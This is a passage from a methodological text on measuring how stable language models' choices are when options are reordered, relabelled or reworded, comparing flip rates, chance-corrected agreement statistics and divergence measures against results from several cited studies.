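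Majorities of a few draws are unreliable when the options are close. With five draws per order, the near-tied model's majority choices match across orders 48 percent of the time. With 101 draws, they still match 26 percent of the time, although its true majority choices never match. *Bias in LLMs as Annotators* (2024) also used majorities. Its models labelled every political statement ten times, and the study took each model's majority label before comparing models.

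At temperature 0, a single one-token answer per presentation is enough to find the majority choice. Two studies that each collect one answer per order may therefore report different quantities under the same name if they use different temperatures. For example, the leaning model would score 0.68 at temperature 1 and 1.00 at temperature 0.

The third method handles more than two presentations by averaging over all pairs of them. If an item has n presentations and n_a of them yield option a, the agreement rate is

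A = Σ n_a (n_a − 1) / [n (n − 1)]

If a model picks X in five of six presentations and Y in one, ten of the fifteen pairs of answers match, so the pairwise agreement rate is 0.67. The share of answers that match the majority is 0.83, and the item scores 0 if only unanimous items count. The lowest possible pairwise rate also depends on the number of presentations. With two options, an even split over six presentations gives 6 matching pairs out of 15, so the rate can't fall below 0.40, but with two presentations it can fall to 0. Average pairwise rates from a study with six templates and a study with two orders are therefore not directly comparable.

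### Order stability in choices about time

Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) ran one of the broadest tests of order and labels in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*. They offered 30 models a choice between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum in ten years ($100,000, $300,000 or $500,000). Most prompts also stated a time horizon, between one month and 50 years, and the model had to choose the more beneficial option for that horizon. The team crossed ten horizon conditions (including no horizon) with the three sums, eight framings, two orders and two label styles (a/b and x/y), which made 960 prompts per model. Each model answered each prompt once.

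*Order stability* in this study is the share of matched prompts that yield the same choice in both orders. Each model has 48 such pairs per horizon. The results for four of the models, two of them small Qwen models from Alibaba, show how much the rate depends on the item:

| Horizon | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 92% | 92% | 92% |
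| 1 month | 29% | 31% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 year | 23% | 6% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 years | 65% | 0% | 100% | 98% |
| 5 years | 83% | 6% | 100% | 94% |
| 10 years | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 50 years | 100% | 100% | 98% | 73% |

Averaged over all ten conditions, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 has an order stability of 62 percent, but its stability varies sharply with the horizon. Its choices reverse in all 48 pairs at a horizon of two years and in none at ten years. At horizons of one to five years, the six-month option is the right answer because only it can pay out in time, but the model picked whichever option came first. By contrast, GPT-5.4's choices are nearly independent of order at horizons up to ten years and less so at 50 years, where both options pay out in time and the larger sum should be the easy choice.

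*Label stability* is the same calculation for a switch from a/b to x/y. Most models were almost perfectly stable when the horizon matched one of the two payment dates. Several model families were less stable at horizons of one to five years, where order also mattered most. For Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the label style made almost no difference even at those horizons. The instability came mostly from order and, to a lesser extent, from framing.

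If a paper reports only how often a model picks each option in each order, readers can still work out a minimum flip rate. If the share choosing the later sum changes by 20 points between orders, at least 20 percent of the pairs flipped. Without a stated horizon, Claude Haiku 4.5 always chose the later sum when it came second and chose it 23 percent of the time when it came first, so it flipped in 77 percent of pairs. Flips in opposite directions cancel, so the shares can be equal even when individual choices change.

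### Retaining a choice under new prompts

Research proposals are a harder test of whether choices stay the same when options are presented differently, because neither option is clearly wrong. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) showed eight models a summary of a machine-learning project and two possible next steps, one recommended by the project's authors and the other taken from a similar paper. Each model judged 80 such pairs once in each order, at temperature 0. The share of pairs on which a model's choice changed with the order ranged from 12.5 percent for GPT-5.2 Pro to 28.7 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5, compared with the 50 percent expected from choosing at random.

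In 169 cases, a model picked the option the authors had not recommended, whichever option came first. Trehan and Chopra re-ran these cases with four variations of the prompt and counted a choice as retained only if the model made it again in both orders.

| Variation | Retained | Changed with order | Reversed in both orders | Single answers that matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant role | 73.4% | 21.3% | 5.3% | 84.0% |
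| No research goal | 66.9% | 26.0% | 7.1% | 79.9% |
| Reworded question | 80.5% | 17.8% | 1.8% | 89.3% |
| Predict the authors' choice | 72.6% | 20.4% | 7.0% | 82.8% |

The last column can be calculated from the other three, because a case that changed with order has one matching answer out of two. Retention requires both answers to match, so it is always the stricter measure, and random choices would be retained 25 percent of the time. The final row covers 157 cases because Gemini 3 Pro was no longer available.

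Two of the variations change more than the presentation. Removing the research goal withholds information that might reasonably affect the choice, and predicting what the authors would do is a different task from choosing what to do. Dropping the assistant role and rewording the question change only the presentation, so their retention rates of 73.4 and 80.5 percent are the relevant measures of its effect.

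These rates probably overstate the effect of the prompt, because the study did not re-run the original prompt unchanged. In a pilot with 35 three-option questions, the team sampled each prompt three times, and a measure of determinism at temperature 0 ranged from 45.7 percent for Llama 4 Maverick to 91.4 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. If models that reason before answering vary this much on identical prompts, some of the lost choices would have changed even with the original prompt. The sample of "stable" choices also includes near-tied cases that happened to match in both orders, and these are likely to fail the second test. The retest left out the 350 cases in which a model chose the authors' option in both orders, and those choices might be firmer.

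### Correcting for chance

Two raters who assign labels at random will sometimes agree. Chance-corrected measures compare the observed agreement rate, A_o, with the rate that some model of chance predicts, A_e:

(A_o − A_e) / (1 − A_e)

Chance-corrected measures of agreement equal 1 for perfect agreement, 0 if agreement is no better than chance, and less than 0 if it is worse. Statisticians developed them for several people labelling the same items. To apply them to a language model, an analyst treats each way of presenting the options as a rater. The options also have to fall into categories that recur across items, such as "sooner" and "later".

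*Cohen's kappa* compares two raters and lets each have its own habits. If P₁(a) is the share of items on which the first presentation yields category a, and P₂(a) is the share for the second, then

A_e = Σ P₁(a) P₂(a)

*Fleiss's kappa* works for any number of raters. Its observed agreement is the average over all pairs, and its expected agreement uses the pooled share of each category, p̄(a):

A_e = Σ p̄(a)²

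*Bias in the Ear of the Listener* (2026) measured how consistent audio models' choices were when the speaker's language, accent or gender changed. It used Fleiss's kappa, treating the variations as raters, and found higher agreement in larger versions of Gemini 2.0.

The choice between the two kappas matters for order effects. Suppose the later sum always comes first in one presentation and second in the other, and a model always picks the option in the same position. Its agreement rate is 0. Under Cohen's formula, the later sum has a share of 1 in one presentation and 0 in the other, so the expected agreement is 0 and kappa is 0. Under Fleiss's formula, the pooled share is 0.5, so the expected agreement is 0.5 and kappa is −1. Cohen's kappa is a poor measure of the instability that a reordering test is meant to find, because it treats a uniform order effect as part of chance.

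*Krippendorff's alpha* is defined through disagreement instead:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

Here D_o is the average distance between two answers to the same item, and D_e is the average distance between two answers drawn at random from the whole data set. If the distance is 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch, and no answers are missing, alpha nearly equals Fleiss's kappa. They differ slightly because the standard formula for D_e never pairs an answer with itself. Alpha can also handle missing answers. It allows graded distances too, so a change from "A is better" to "tie" can count for less than a change from "A is better" to "B is better".

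*AC1*, from the statistician Kilem Gwet, rests on the idea that raters guess only on some of the items. With K categories,

A_e = Σ p̄(a) [1 − p̄(a)] / (K − 1)

For two categories, Gwet's expected agreement is 2p̄(1 − p̄), which is the rate of *disagreement* expected under Fleiss's formula. The two expected agreements are equal when both categories are equally common. As one category's share approaches 1, Fleiss's expected agreement rises toward 1 and Gwet's falls toward 0.

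The imaginary models show what the corrections do. Suppose each model answers many items once per order, with the same probabilities on every item:

| Model | Agreement rate | Cohen's kappa | Fleiss's kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Position follower | 0.00 | 0 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Leaning | 0.68 | 0 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Near-tied | 0.495 | 0 | −0.01 | −0.01 |

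Cohen's kappa is 0 for all four because its expected agreement then has the same formula as agreement between single draws. The kappas are high only if the model picks X on some items and Y on others, and picks X on largely the same items in both presentations. A model that favors the same category throughout can't get a high kappa, however firm its choices are.

### The prevalence problem

Two models that each answer 100 items in two orders and make the same choice both times on 90 of them have the same agreement rate, but their scores can be very different because the score also depends on how common each category is.

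| Model | Both X | X, then Y | Y, then X | Both Y | Agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 45 | 5 | 5 | 45 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Lopsided | 90 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0.90 | −0.05 | 0.89 |

The balanced model picks X half the time in each order, so its expected agreement is 0.5 and kappa is (0.90 − 0.50)/0.50 = 0.80. The lopsided model picks X on 95 items in each order, so its expected agreement is 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905 and kappa is (0.90 − 0.905)/0.095 = −0.05. Cohen's kappa, Fleiss's kappa and alpha round to the same values for both models.

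Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, use almost the same numbers to argue *for* chance correction. Two raters who each give the same label 95 percent of the time should agree on 90.5 percent of items by chance, so an observed agreement of 90 percent is slightly below chance. This is a good argument when the model is judging other texts. If a judge calls nearly every summary accurate and never flags the same summary twice, its flags are useless, and a kappa near zero correctly reflects that.

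But kappa obscures how often reordering changes a decision, which is 10 percent of the time for both models. The model with lopsided choices may simply prefer X strongly. In the study of temporal preferences, when the prompt stated no horizon, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 chose the later sum in 44 of 48 cases in one order and in all 48 in the other. Rios-Sialer and colleagues reasonably describe this as a stable preference. The two orders agree in 92 percent of cases, but Cohen's kappa is 0 and Fleiss's is −0.04, while AC1 is 0.91. At a horizon of one year, Claude Opus 4.7 chose the sooner sum every time, so its kappa is 0 divided by 0, which is undefined.

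AC1 avoids these results, but it also gives high scores to any lopsided set of answers with few flips, including those of a judge that ignores the text and almost always returns the same label.

The correction also depends on how the analyst names the categories. In the research-direction study, Gemini 3 Pro made the same choice in both orders on 82.5 percent of pairs, and Llama 4 Maverick did so on 80 percent. If the categories are "the authors' option" and "the other option", Fleiss's kappa is 0.52 for Gemini and 0.60 for Llama, so Llama ranks higher. Gemini scores lower because it chose the authors' option more often, 76 percent of the time compared with 55 percent for Llama. If the analyst instead labels the options in each pair X and Y by coin flip, both categories should be about equally common, and the same answers give expected kappas of 0.65 for Gemini and 0.60 for Llama.

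In many preference studies, every item has its own options, as with the lease and the bridge, so there are no natural categories and any labels are arbitrary. With two options per item and choices split evenly between the labels, kappa equals twice the agreement rate minus one, so it adds no information beyond that rate.

### Presentations as raters

Kappa statistics define chance agreement as the agreement expected from two raters who assign categories independently, each at fixed rates, without looking at the items. People hired to code thousands of texts can come close to this when they get tired. A language model that ignores the content of the options is more likely to follow their position or labels, so its answers to the two presentations are not independent.

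A model that always picks the option in the same position never agrees with itself when the two presentations reverse the order of the options, but always agrees when they are paraphrases that keep the order. In the second case, its kappa is 1 if each category comes first on half of the items. No single chance rate fits both tests. A high kappa across paraphrases is therefore evidence that a model attended to the options only if the test also varies their order.

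Different raters can also make different mistakes, so agreement between people is some evidence that they are responding to something in the text. Agreement between presentations is weaker evidence, because the same model, with the same training and biases, responds to all of them. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of LLM-based Evaluations under Perturbations* (Chaudhary, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) explicitly treats a model's ratings under different prompts as if they came from independent raters. Google's Gemini 1, now long superseded, rated summaries and chatbot replies on ten qualities. One prompt asked for a rating directly, one defined the quality, one gave two examples, and one asked for step-by-step reasoning. Alpha across the four prompts ranged from 0.41 to 0.85, depending on the quality.

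Gemini's alpha was higher than that of three human experts on seven of the ten qualities, and the paper concludes that the model was robust to variations in the prompt. The comparison is uneven because Gemini is one model, while the experts are three people who may have real differences of opinion. For fluency, for example, Gemini's alpha across prompts was 0.71, compared with 0.59 among the experts, but adding Gemini's ratings to the experts' lowered alpha to between −0.47 and −0.49, depending on the prompt. Gemini's ratings were consistent because it repeated the same unusual judgments. The prompts also differed in more than presentation, since definitions and examples tell the model what to look for. An alpha of 0.41 could partly reflect what the model learned from them.

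Chance correction makes sense for annotation, where the categories recur and a rater that always gives the same label is useless. For preferences, a lopsided set of choices is often the finding itself, and treating it as chance discards it. A more informative report gives the plain agreement rate and how often the model chose each category, and compares the agreement rate with what an indifferent model and a model that chooses by position would get in the same test.

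### Agreement between identical runs

Many published values of alpha come from repeated runs of an unchanged prompt, so they measure how randomly the model chooses, not how presentation affects its choices. Papers often use the same words for both. *Prompt Stability Scoring for Text Annotation with Large Language Models* (2024) measures them separately, with one alpha across repeated runs of a prompt and another across its paraphrases.

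Haldar and Hockenmaier studied repetition only. They had three open-weight models judge every item three times with the same prompt and settings, at a temperature of 0.6. On one task, deciding whether a summary contradicted its source, alpha across the three runs was 0.33 for Llama 3.1, 0.63 for a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 and 0.79 for Qwen 3. On MT-Bench, where a judge decides which of two chatbots gave the better answers or declares a tie, alpha was 0.27, 0.51 and 0.56 for the same models in the same order.

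Qwen 3 gave the same MT-Bench verdict in all three runs in only 61.3 percent of cases. Its average agreement between pairs of runs must be between 61 and 74 percent, because when only two of the three runs agree, one of the three pairs still matches. The chatbots appeared in the same order in every run, so any tendency to favour the first one would not have shown up as disagreement. Also swapping their order could have revealed more instability.

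Turning off sampling makes a model's runs agree perfectly, but it doesn't make the judgments better. On the summaries, Qwen 3's balanced accuracy against human labels was 79.2 percent without sampling, compared with an average of 79.4 percent for a single sampled run and 80.6 percent for a majority vote over the three sampled runs. Haldar and Hockenmaier say that turning off sampling hurts performance, but for all three judges the loss was no larger than the standard deviation between runs, so it is safer to conclude that accuracy stayed about the same.

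### Verbal grades

Researchers often describe kappa in words, usually with the scale that Landis and Koch proposed in 1977. On that scale, values from 0.21 to 0.40 are fair, 0.41 to 0.60 moderate, 0.61 to 0.80 substantial and anything higher almost perfect. *Potential and Perils of Large Language Models as Judges* (Bedemariam, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) gives the common reading of alpha, in which values above 0.80 are strong, values from 0.67 to 0.80 acceptable and lower values low.

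These grades are unreliable even for comparing raters, which is what they were meant for. Bedemariam and colleagues had people and several models rate, on a three-point scale, how well the parts of 70 thematic summaries fitted together. The human ratings matched Claude 2.1's in 79 percent of cases, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.41 and an ordinal alpha of 0.60. The same ratings therefore show moderate agreement by kappa but low agreement by alpha, although alpha is the higher number. The human ratings matched Llama 3.3's more often than Claude Sonnet 3.5's (79 percent compared with 76), but the kappa for Llama 3.3 was lower (0.39 compared with 0.44), which puts its agreement one grade below Claude Sonnet 3.5's.

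The grades are even less justified for one model answering twice. An alpha of 0.80 is a demanding standard for several people who may sincerely disagree about a text. The invariance principle requires identical choice distributions, but a model that meets it will still score well below 1 on single draws if its choice probabilities are nearly even. The grade can therefore depend more on the sampling settings than on the presentation. Suppose a model favors X on half of its items and Y on the other half, and chooses its favorite with probability 0.95 when it comes first and 0.70 when it comes second. On single draws at temperature 1, its Fleiss's kappa is 0.36, which is graded "fair". At temperature 0, its kappa is 1, which is graded "perfect", although the underlying probabilities are the same.

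*Prompt Stability Scoring* treats 0.8 as a reference point, which is more sensible than treating it as a pass mark but still needs a justification. How much instability is tolerable depends on how the choices will be used. A kappa of 0.81 counts as almost perfect agreement, but if a model picks two categories equally often, it means that reordering the options changes 9.5 percent of the model's choices.

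## How divergence and agreement are related

The indifferent model picks X half the time in either order, so the divergence between its two choice distributions is 0. But if it answers once in each order, the two answers match only half the time. Randomness that is the same under every presentation lowers the raw agreement rate, which makes the model look unstable, but doesn't affect the divergence. An experimenter can measure this randomness by repeating each presentation unchanged, then subtract it.

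### From agreement to distance

Suppose an item has two presentations with choice distributions P and Q. Two independent draws from the first presentation match with probability Σ P(a)², and two from the second match with probability Σ Q(a)². The average of the two is the agreement *within* presentations:

W = ½ Σ P(a)² + ½ Σ Q(a)²

The agreement *between* presentations, with one draw from each, is the single-draw agreement rate:

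B = Σ P(a) Q(a)

Subtracting the second from the first gives

W − B = ½ Σ [P(a)² − 2P(a)Q(a) + Q(a)²] = ½ Σ [P(a) − Q(a)]²

This is half the squared Euclidean distance between the two distributions. It is zero only if they are identical, so it is a divergence measure, even though it can be computed entirely from how often choices match. We can call it the *excess disagreement*, because it is how much more often two answers differ when the presentation changes than when it stays the same.

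With two options, if the probability of X rises by d, the probability of Y falls by d. The squared differences add up to 2d², and half of that is d², the square of the total variation distance.

Two draws from the leaning model match with probability 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905 when X is first and 0.70² + 0.30² = 0.58 when X is second, so W, their average, is 0.7425. The model's agreement between orders is 0.68, and the difference is 0.0625, or 0.25². For the near-tied model, the difference is 0.505 − 0.495 = 0.01, or 0.10². The difference is 1.00 − 0.00 = 1 for the position follower and 0.50 − 0.50 = 0 for the indifferent model.

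This splits a flip rate into two parts. The leaning model's flip rate of 0.32 consists of 0.2575 from choice randomness and 0.0625 from the presentation effect. For the near-tied model, choice randomness accounts for 0.495 of the 0.505 flip rate.

The excess disagreement is also closely related to Jensen–Shannon divergence. The probability that two draws from one distribution differ, 1 − Σ p², behaves like an entropy, since it is 0 when the choice is certain and highest when the choice is evenly split. *Information as Distinctions* (2013) calls it logical entropy and traces it to the statistician Gini. Jensen–Shannon divergence is the entropy of the pooled distribution minus the average entropy of the separate distributions. Using logical entropy in this formula gives half the excess disagreement, which for the leaning model is 0.28875 − 0.2575 = 0.03125. The usual entropy gives more weight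 to changes in probabilities near 0 and 1, so the leaning model's Jensen–Shannon divergence is about twelve times the near-tied model's, while its excess disagreement is only about six times as high.

### Repeats as a baseline

Some studies measure both kinds of disagreement. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) tested three closed GPT models on questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. The models answered the questions with the options in four orders, and answered them twice in one of those orders.

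| Model | Answers that changed on repeating | Answers that changed on reordering | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-6.1-sol | 1.7% | 1.6% | −0.1 |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 6.2% | 6.7% | 0.5 |
| gpt-6-luna | 16.8% | 21.0% | 4.2 |

When the options were reordered, gpt-6-luna changed a fifth of its answers. Without the repeats, the order would seem to explain all of these changes, but most would probably have happened anyway. Of the three models, only gpt-6-luna has a difference between reordered and repeated runs that is distinguishable from zero.

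The excess disagreement is a squared distance, so a small value can correspond to a much larger shift in probability. If every question contributed equally to gpt-6-luna's 4.2 points, and the probability moved between only two options, each shift would be about 20 points. Under the same assumptions, an excess of only half a point would correspond to shifts of about 7 points. *Function-Preserving Audits of Visual Weight Readers* (2026), which also uses repeats of identical prompts as a baseline, rightly warns that a small difference from the baseline does not show that the distributions are the same.

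Subtracting the baseline can change how models compare. In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5 gave matching answers to equivalent prompts 85.7 percent of the time, and the small open model Qwen3.5-9B did so 57.3 percent of the time. On identical prompts, the rates were 93.7 and 64.8 percent, respectively. The excess disagreement is therefore about 8 points for both models, and nearly all of the gap between them on equivalent prompts comes from choice randomness.

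That study repeated only the original prompts and acknowledges that repeating both versions would be better. The leaning model shows why. Repeats of the order with X first differ 9.5 percent of the time, so using only that order gives an apparent excess of 32 − 9.5 = 22.5 points. Repeats of the other order differ 42 percent of the time, so using only that order gives 32 − 42 = −10 points. Subtracting the average of the two repeat rates, 25.75 percent, gives the correct excess of 6.25 points.

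*Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) averages the reruns from both sides. It varied the instructions for a model that compares two chatbots' answers, and grouped the comparisons by the margin between the answers. The excess disagreement ranged from 7.6 to 23.4 points and was highest at intermediate margins.

Randomness in a model's choices also weakens the presentation effect itself. Suppose a coin toss replaces half of the position follower's answers. The follower then picks X with probability 0.75 when X is first and 0.25 when X is second. The total variation distance falls from 1 to 0.5, and the excess disagreement falls from 1 to 0.25. *JudgeSense* (2026), which tests models that judge other models' answers, describes how noisy sampling can hide sensitivity to wording in the same way. When a judge often gives different answers to identical prompts, the measured effect of paraphrasing moves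 toward zero. GPT-5 and Qwen3.5-9B could therefore have the same excess disagreement even if the prompt's wording influences Qwen3.5-9B's answers more than GPT-5's.

Divergences computed from token probabilities, unlike comparisons of sampled answers, don't need a baseline from repeated runs of the same prompt. *Compared to What?* (2026), which compares ways of testing whether a change to a prompt matters, points out that a fixed prompt yields the same next-token probabilities each time, so there is no sampling noise to subtract.

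### The smallest possible disagreement

The formula for B assumes the two draws are independent, but they could be linked, for example if the same random number determined both. A *coupling* is any way of making the two draws together that leaves each presentation's choice distribution unchanged. The total variation distance is the lowest disagreement rate any coupling can achieve.

This follows from a limit on each option. Both draws can't be option a more often than either presentation yields a, so they are both a with probability at most min[P(a), Q(a)]. Added up over the options, the agreement rate is at most

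Σ min[P(a), Q(a)] = 1 − TV(P, Q)

The leaning model can choose X in both orders at most 70 percent of the time and Y in both at most 5 percent of the time, so its choices must differ in at least 25 percent of the pairs. This minimum equals the total variation distance between its choice distributions in the two orders.

The flip rate reaches this minimum when the same random number between 0 and 1 determines the choice in both orders. The model picks X if the number is below 0.95 when X is first, and if it is below 0.70 when X is second. Each order keeps its correct probabilities, and the choices differ only when the number falls between 0.70 and 0.95. With independent draws, the flip rate is 0.32 because the choices can also differ by chance.

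Because of this bound, if a study reports only a flip rate, the average total variation distance across its items is probably no higher than that rate, apart from sampling error. One run per presentation isn't enough to show how much lower the distance is. *Brittlebench* (2026), a benchmark of sensitivity to prompts, has this limitation, so it treats its estimate of the variation due to prompts as an upper bound.

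Readers can calculate a minimum flip rate from a study that reports only probabilities. Mozo Quesada and colleagues asked whether the first of two sentences was more stereotypical than the second, then swapped the sentences. In the most extreme case, the probability of picking the stereotypical sentence was 1.00 in one order and 0.005 in the other. The choice must therefore differ in at least 99.5 percent of pairs of answers, however the two answers are correlated.

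Linked draws can also disagree more often than independent ones. If an experimenter uses the same random seed for both orders, a model that gives "A" and "B" equal probabilities may return the same letter each time. Because that letter stands for a different option after the swap, the model's choice would flip on every item, while repeats with the same seed would always match. Its results would then look the same as the position follower's. Using a fresh seed for each draw avoids this.

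### The four models compared

The table shows all the measures for the four imaginary models. Higher values mean more agreement for the kappas and AC1, and more disagreement or a larger shift for the other measures. As before, the chance-corrected values assume that a model has the same probabilities on every item.

| Measure | Indifferent | Near-tied | Leaning | Position follower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
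| Total variation distance | 0 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| KL divergence, X first as reference (bits) | 0 | 0.029 | 0.467 | infinite |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence (bits) | 0 | 0.007 | 0.085 | 1.000 |
| Excess disagreement | 0 | 0.01 | 0.0625 | 1.00 |
| Disagreement between repeats | 0.50 | 0.495 | 0.2575 | 0 |
| Flip rate, single draws | 0.50 | 0.505 | 0.32 | 1.00 |
| Flip rate, majority choices | undefined | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
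| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fleiss's kappa | 0 | −0.01 | −0.11 | −1.00 |
| AC1 | 0 | −0.01 | 0.55 | −1.00 |

The leaning model is less stable than the indifferent and near-tied models by every divergence measure, yet it has the lowest single-draw flip rate of the four. Although it shifts by 25 points between orders, its choices are much less random than those of the other two, and this lowers its flip rate more than the shift raises it.

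Comparing majority choices also reverses the ranking of the leaning and near-tied models, but for a different reason. A majority choice changes only when the probability crosses one half, no matter how far the probability moves. By this measure, the near-tied model is as unstable as the position follower, even though the position follower's probability shifts ten times as much.

Single-draw flip rates are most misleading when comparing the indifferent and near-tied models. The rates are 0.50 and 0.505, so an experimenter would need tens of thousands of items to tell the models apart this way. But changing the order of the options has no effect on the indifferent model and changes the near-tied model's usual choice every time. Total variation clearly distinguishes the two, since it is 0 for the indifferent model and 0.10 for the near-tied one.

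Fleiss's kappa ranks the models in the same order as the divergence measures, even though it measures agreement. If all items have the same probabilities, its chance correction cancels the choice randomness because it uses the pooled distribution for every item. With two presentations, kappa is then minus half the excess disagreement, divided by the disagreement expected by chance. For the leaning model, that is −0.03125/0.28875 = −0.11. This relationship no longer holds when the items differ. If the leaning model favored X on half the items and Y on the rest, its excess disagreement would still be 0.0625, but its kappa would rise to 0.36.

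The word "consistency" can be misleading, as the row for repeats shows. Wu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating LLM Consistency*, use it for the similarity of responses to one unchanged prompt. They drew ten responses to each of 100 prompts, asked 2,976 people to rate the similarity of pairs of responses, and found that existing automatic measures approximated the ratings poorly. This kind of consistency matters to someone who wants to know whether asking again would bring a different answer. But the position follower would be perfectly consistent in this sense, because its answer changes only when someone reorders the options.

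### When every answer is certain

The two families of measures treat randomness in a model's choices differently, but there is no such randomness if the model always gives the same answer to the same presentation. Repeats always match, so the excess disagreement equals the flip rate. The average entropy is zero, so the Jensen–Shannon divergence equals the entropy of the pooled distribution. Both then depend only on the share of presentations for which the model chooses each option. This roughly holds in studies that collect one-token answers at temperature 0.

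With two options and six presentations, there are four possible splits:

| Split | Jensen–Shannon divergence (bits) | Pairwise agreement | Share voting with the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 to 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 to 1 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| 4 to 2 | 0.92 | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| 3 to 3 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

Both measures rank the splits in the same order, but the gaps between splits differ. The first dissenting vote adds most of the divergence, and going from a 4–2 split to a 3–3 split adds only 0.08 bits.

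With three or more options, divergence and agreement can even rank sets of votes differently. Votes split 3 to 3 and votes split 4 to 1 to 1 both have six matching pairs out of fifteen, so their pairwise agreement is 0.40. The divergence is 1.00 bit for the first split and 1.25 bits for the second, because the second spreads its votes over three options instead of two.

*Flip-Flop Consistency* (2025) trains models to respond less to changes in wording and measures success by pairwise agreement, the probability that two randomly chosen variations of an item's prompt yield the same label. It also reports the average F1 score, which measures how well the labels match the correct ones, because a model that gave every item the same label would have perfect agreement.

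A vote split doesn't show which change in the presentation caused it. Scherrer and colleagues used three templates, each in two orders. If a model always chooses X under two of the templates but chooses entirely by position under the third, the votes split 5 to 1, just as they would if the model had given a single stray answer.

A split of 4 to 2 is ambiguous. The model may follow position under two templates, or it may choose Y under one template in both orders. The single score for all six presentations is the same in both cases, but the analyst can tell them apart by comparing the two orders within each template. The choices match in one of the three templates in the first case and in all three in the second.

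### Sensitivity and consistency in text classification

*What Did I Do Wrong?* (Errica, Siracusano and colleagues, 2024) proposes two measures, *sensitivity* and *consistency*. They compare different things, though their names sound like opposites. The study, written for developers who use language models to sort texts into categories, tested Llama 3, Mixtral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o on five data sets, with 30 wordings of each task description.

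Sensitivity is the entropy of the pooled distribution, divided by its maximum, the logarithm of the number of labels:

S = H(p̄) / log C

Errica and colleagues set the temperature to 0, so the answers to any one wording hardly vary, and their sensitivity scores are essentially rescaled Jensen–Shannon divergences. At temperature 1, the same formula would also count randomness in the model's choices. It would give 1.00 to the indifferent model, the near-tied model and the position follower, and 0.67 to the leaning model.

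The paper describes sensitivity as orthogonal to output uncertainty, the randomness of answers to a single fixed prompt. This is reasonable at temperature 0, where there is hardly any randomness, but it doesn't follow from the definition of sensitivity. A developer who computed sensitivity from sampled answers could spend time rewording a prompt whose answers vary just as much when the wording stays the same.

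The number of labels also affects the score. In one task, models sorted questions by the type of answer needed, such as a number or a person. The published scores fit a scale with seven labels, one for each of the six types and one for invalid answers. On that scale, sensitivity is 0.08 when one of 30 answers differs from the rest, 0.36 when the answers split evenly between two labels, and 1 only when they spread evenly over all seven. With two labels, an even split would give 1, so scores from tasks with different numbers of labels are not directly comparable.

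The measure was still useful for finding faults. Llama 3's ten most sensitive questions all asked for dates, and Errica and colleagues added a sentence saying that dates count as numbers. For the question about when the Hindenburg crashed, correct answers rose from 17 to 29 out of 30, and sensitivity fell from 0.67 to 0.08.

Some of the measured sensitivity may come from rewordings that changed the task. One data set asks whether one statement entails another, with two possible labels. Language models wrote the rewordings, and several of them ask instead whether the relationship is entailment, contradiction or neutrality. The rest of the prompt stayed the same, so a model could be asked to choose among three relationships but given only two labels.

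Consistency compares different items. For two texts x and x′ that belong to the same category, it is

C = 1 − TV(p̄ₓ, p̄ₓ′)

where each p̄ is the pooled distribution over the 30 wordings. The study averages this over all pairs of texts in the category. If a model's label for each text never changes with the wording, the total variation distance between two texts is either 0 or 1, and consistency is simply the agreement rate between texts.

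A model can therefore be both insensitive and inconsistent. On abstracts from seven scientific fields, Llama 3 had a sensitivity of 0.043 with the simplest prompt, but a consistency of 0.479. It nearly always gave an abstract the same label, whatever the wording, but often gave different labels to abstracts from the same field. Conversely, a model that picks labels at random scores about 1 on both measures, because its pooled distribution is equally flat for every text. The position follower would also score 1 on both in a balanced test with two labels.

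Most studies of preferences can use sensitivity but not consistency. Consistency requires items that should receive the same answer because they share a correct category, and a choice between a lease and a bridge has no correct category.

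## Bias toward a position or a label

Divergences and flip rates measure how much a model's choices change between presentations, but showing the direction of the change requires a signed measure. If the leaning model's probabilities of 0.95 and 0.70 were swapped, it would lean toward the last option instead of the first, but its total variation distance, Jensen–Shannon divergence and flip rate would stay the same.

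### The share of first-position choices

The simplest signed measure is the share of answers that pick whichever option comes first. Suppose a model picks X with probability p₁ when X is first and p₂ when X is second. When X is second, picking the first option means picking Y, so the share over both orders is

F = ½ [p₁ + (1 − p₂)] = ½ + ½ (p₁ − p₂)

The share is above one half if the model leans toward whichever option comes first and below one half if it leans toward whichever comes second. Subtracting one half from the share and doubling the result gives p₁ − p₂, whose absolute value is the total variation distance. The share is 0.625 for the leaning model, 0.55 for the near-tied model, 1 for the position follower and 0.50 for the indifferent model.

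How often a model picks the first option is a measure of position bias only if each option comes first equally often. If a data set usually lists the better option first, a model that responds only to content will also pick the first option most of the time.

Flips in opposite directions cancel when the share of choices that go to a position is averaged over items, so this share should be reported with the flip rate. *FiRE* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports both kinds of measure for models that compare translations. Its *position consistency* is an agreement rate, the share of pairs that get the same judgment after a swap. Its *position fairness* is the distribution of judgments over "first", "second" and "tie", pooled over both orders.

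When a model answers each item once in each order, the share of first-position choices depends on the flip rate and on which position the model chooses when it flips. If the model picks the same option both times, it chooses each position once, so only flipped items can move the share away from one half. The share's distance from one half therefore equals the flip rate times the distance from one half among the flipped items alone. For example, a share of 0.60 can mean that the model flips on 20 percent of items and always chooses the first position on them, or that it flips on 40 percent and chooses the first position on three quarters of them.

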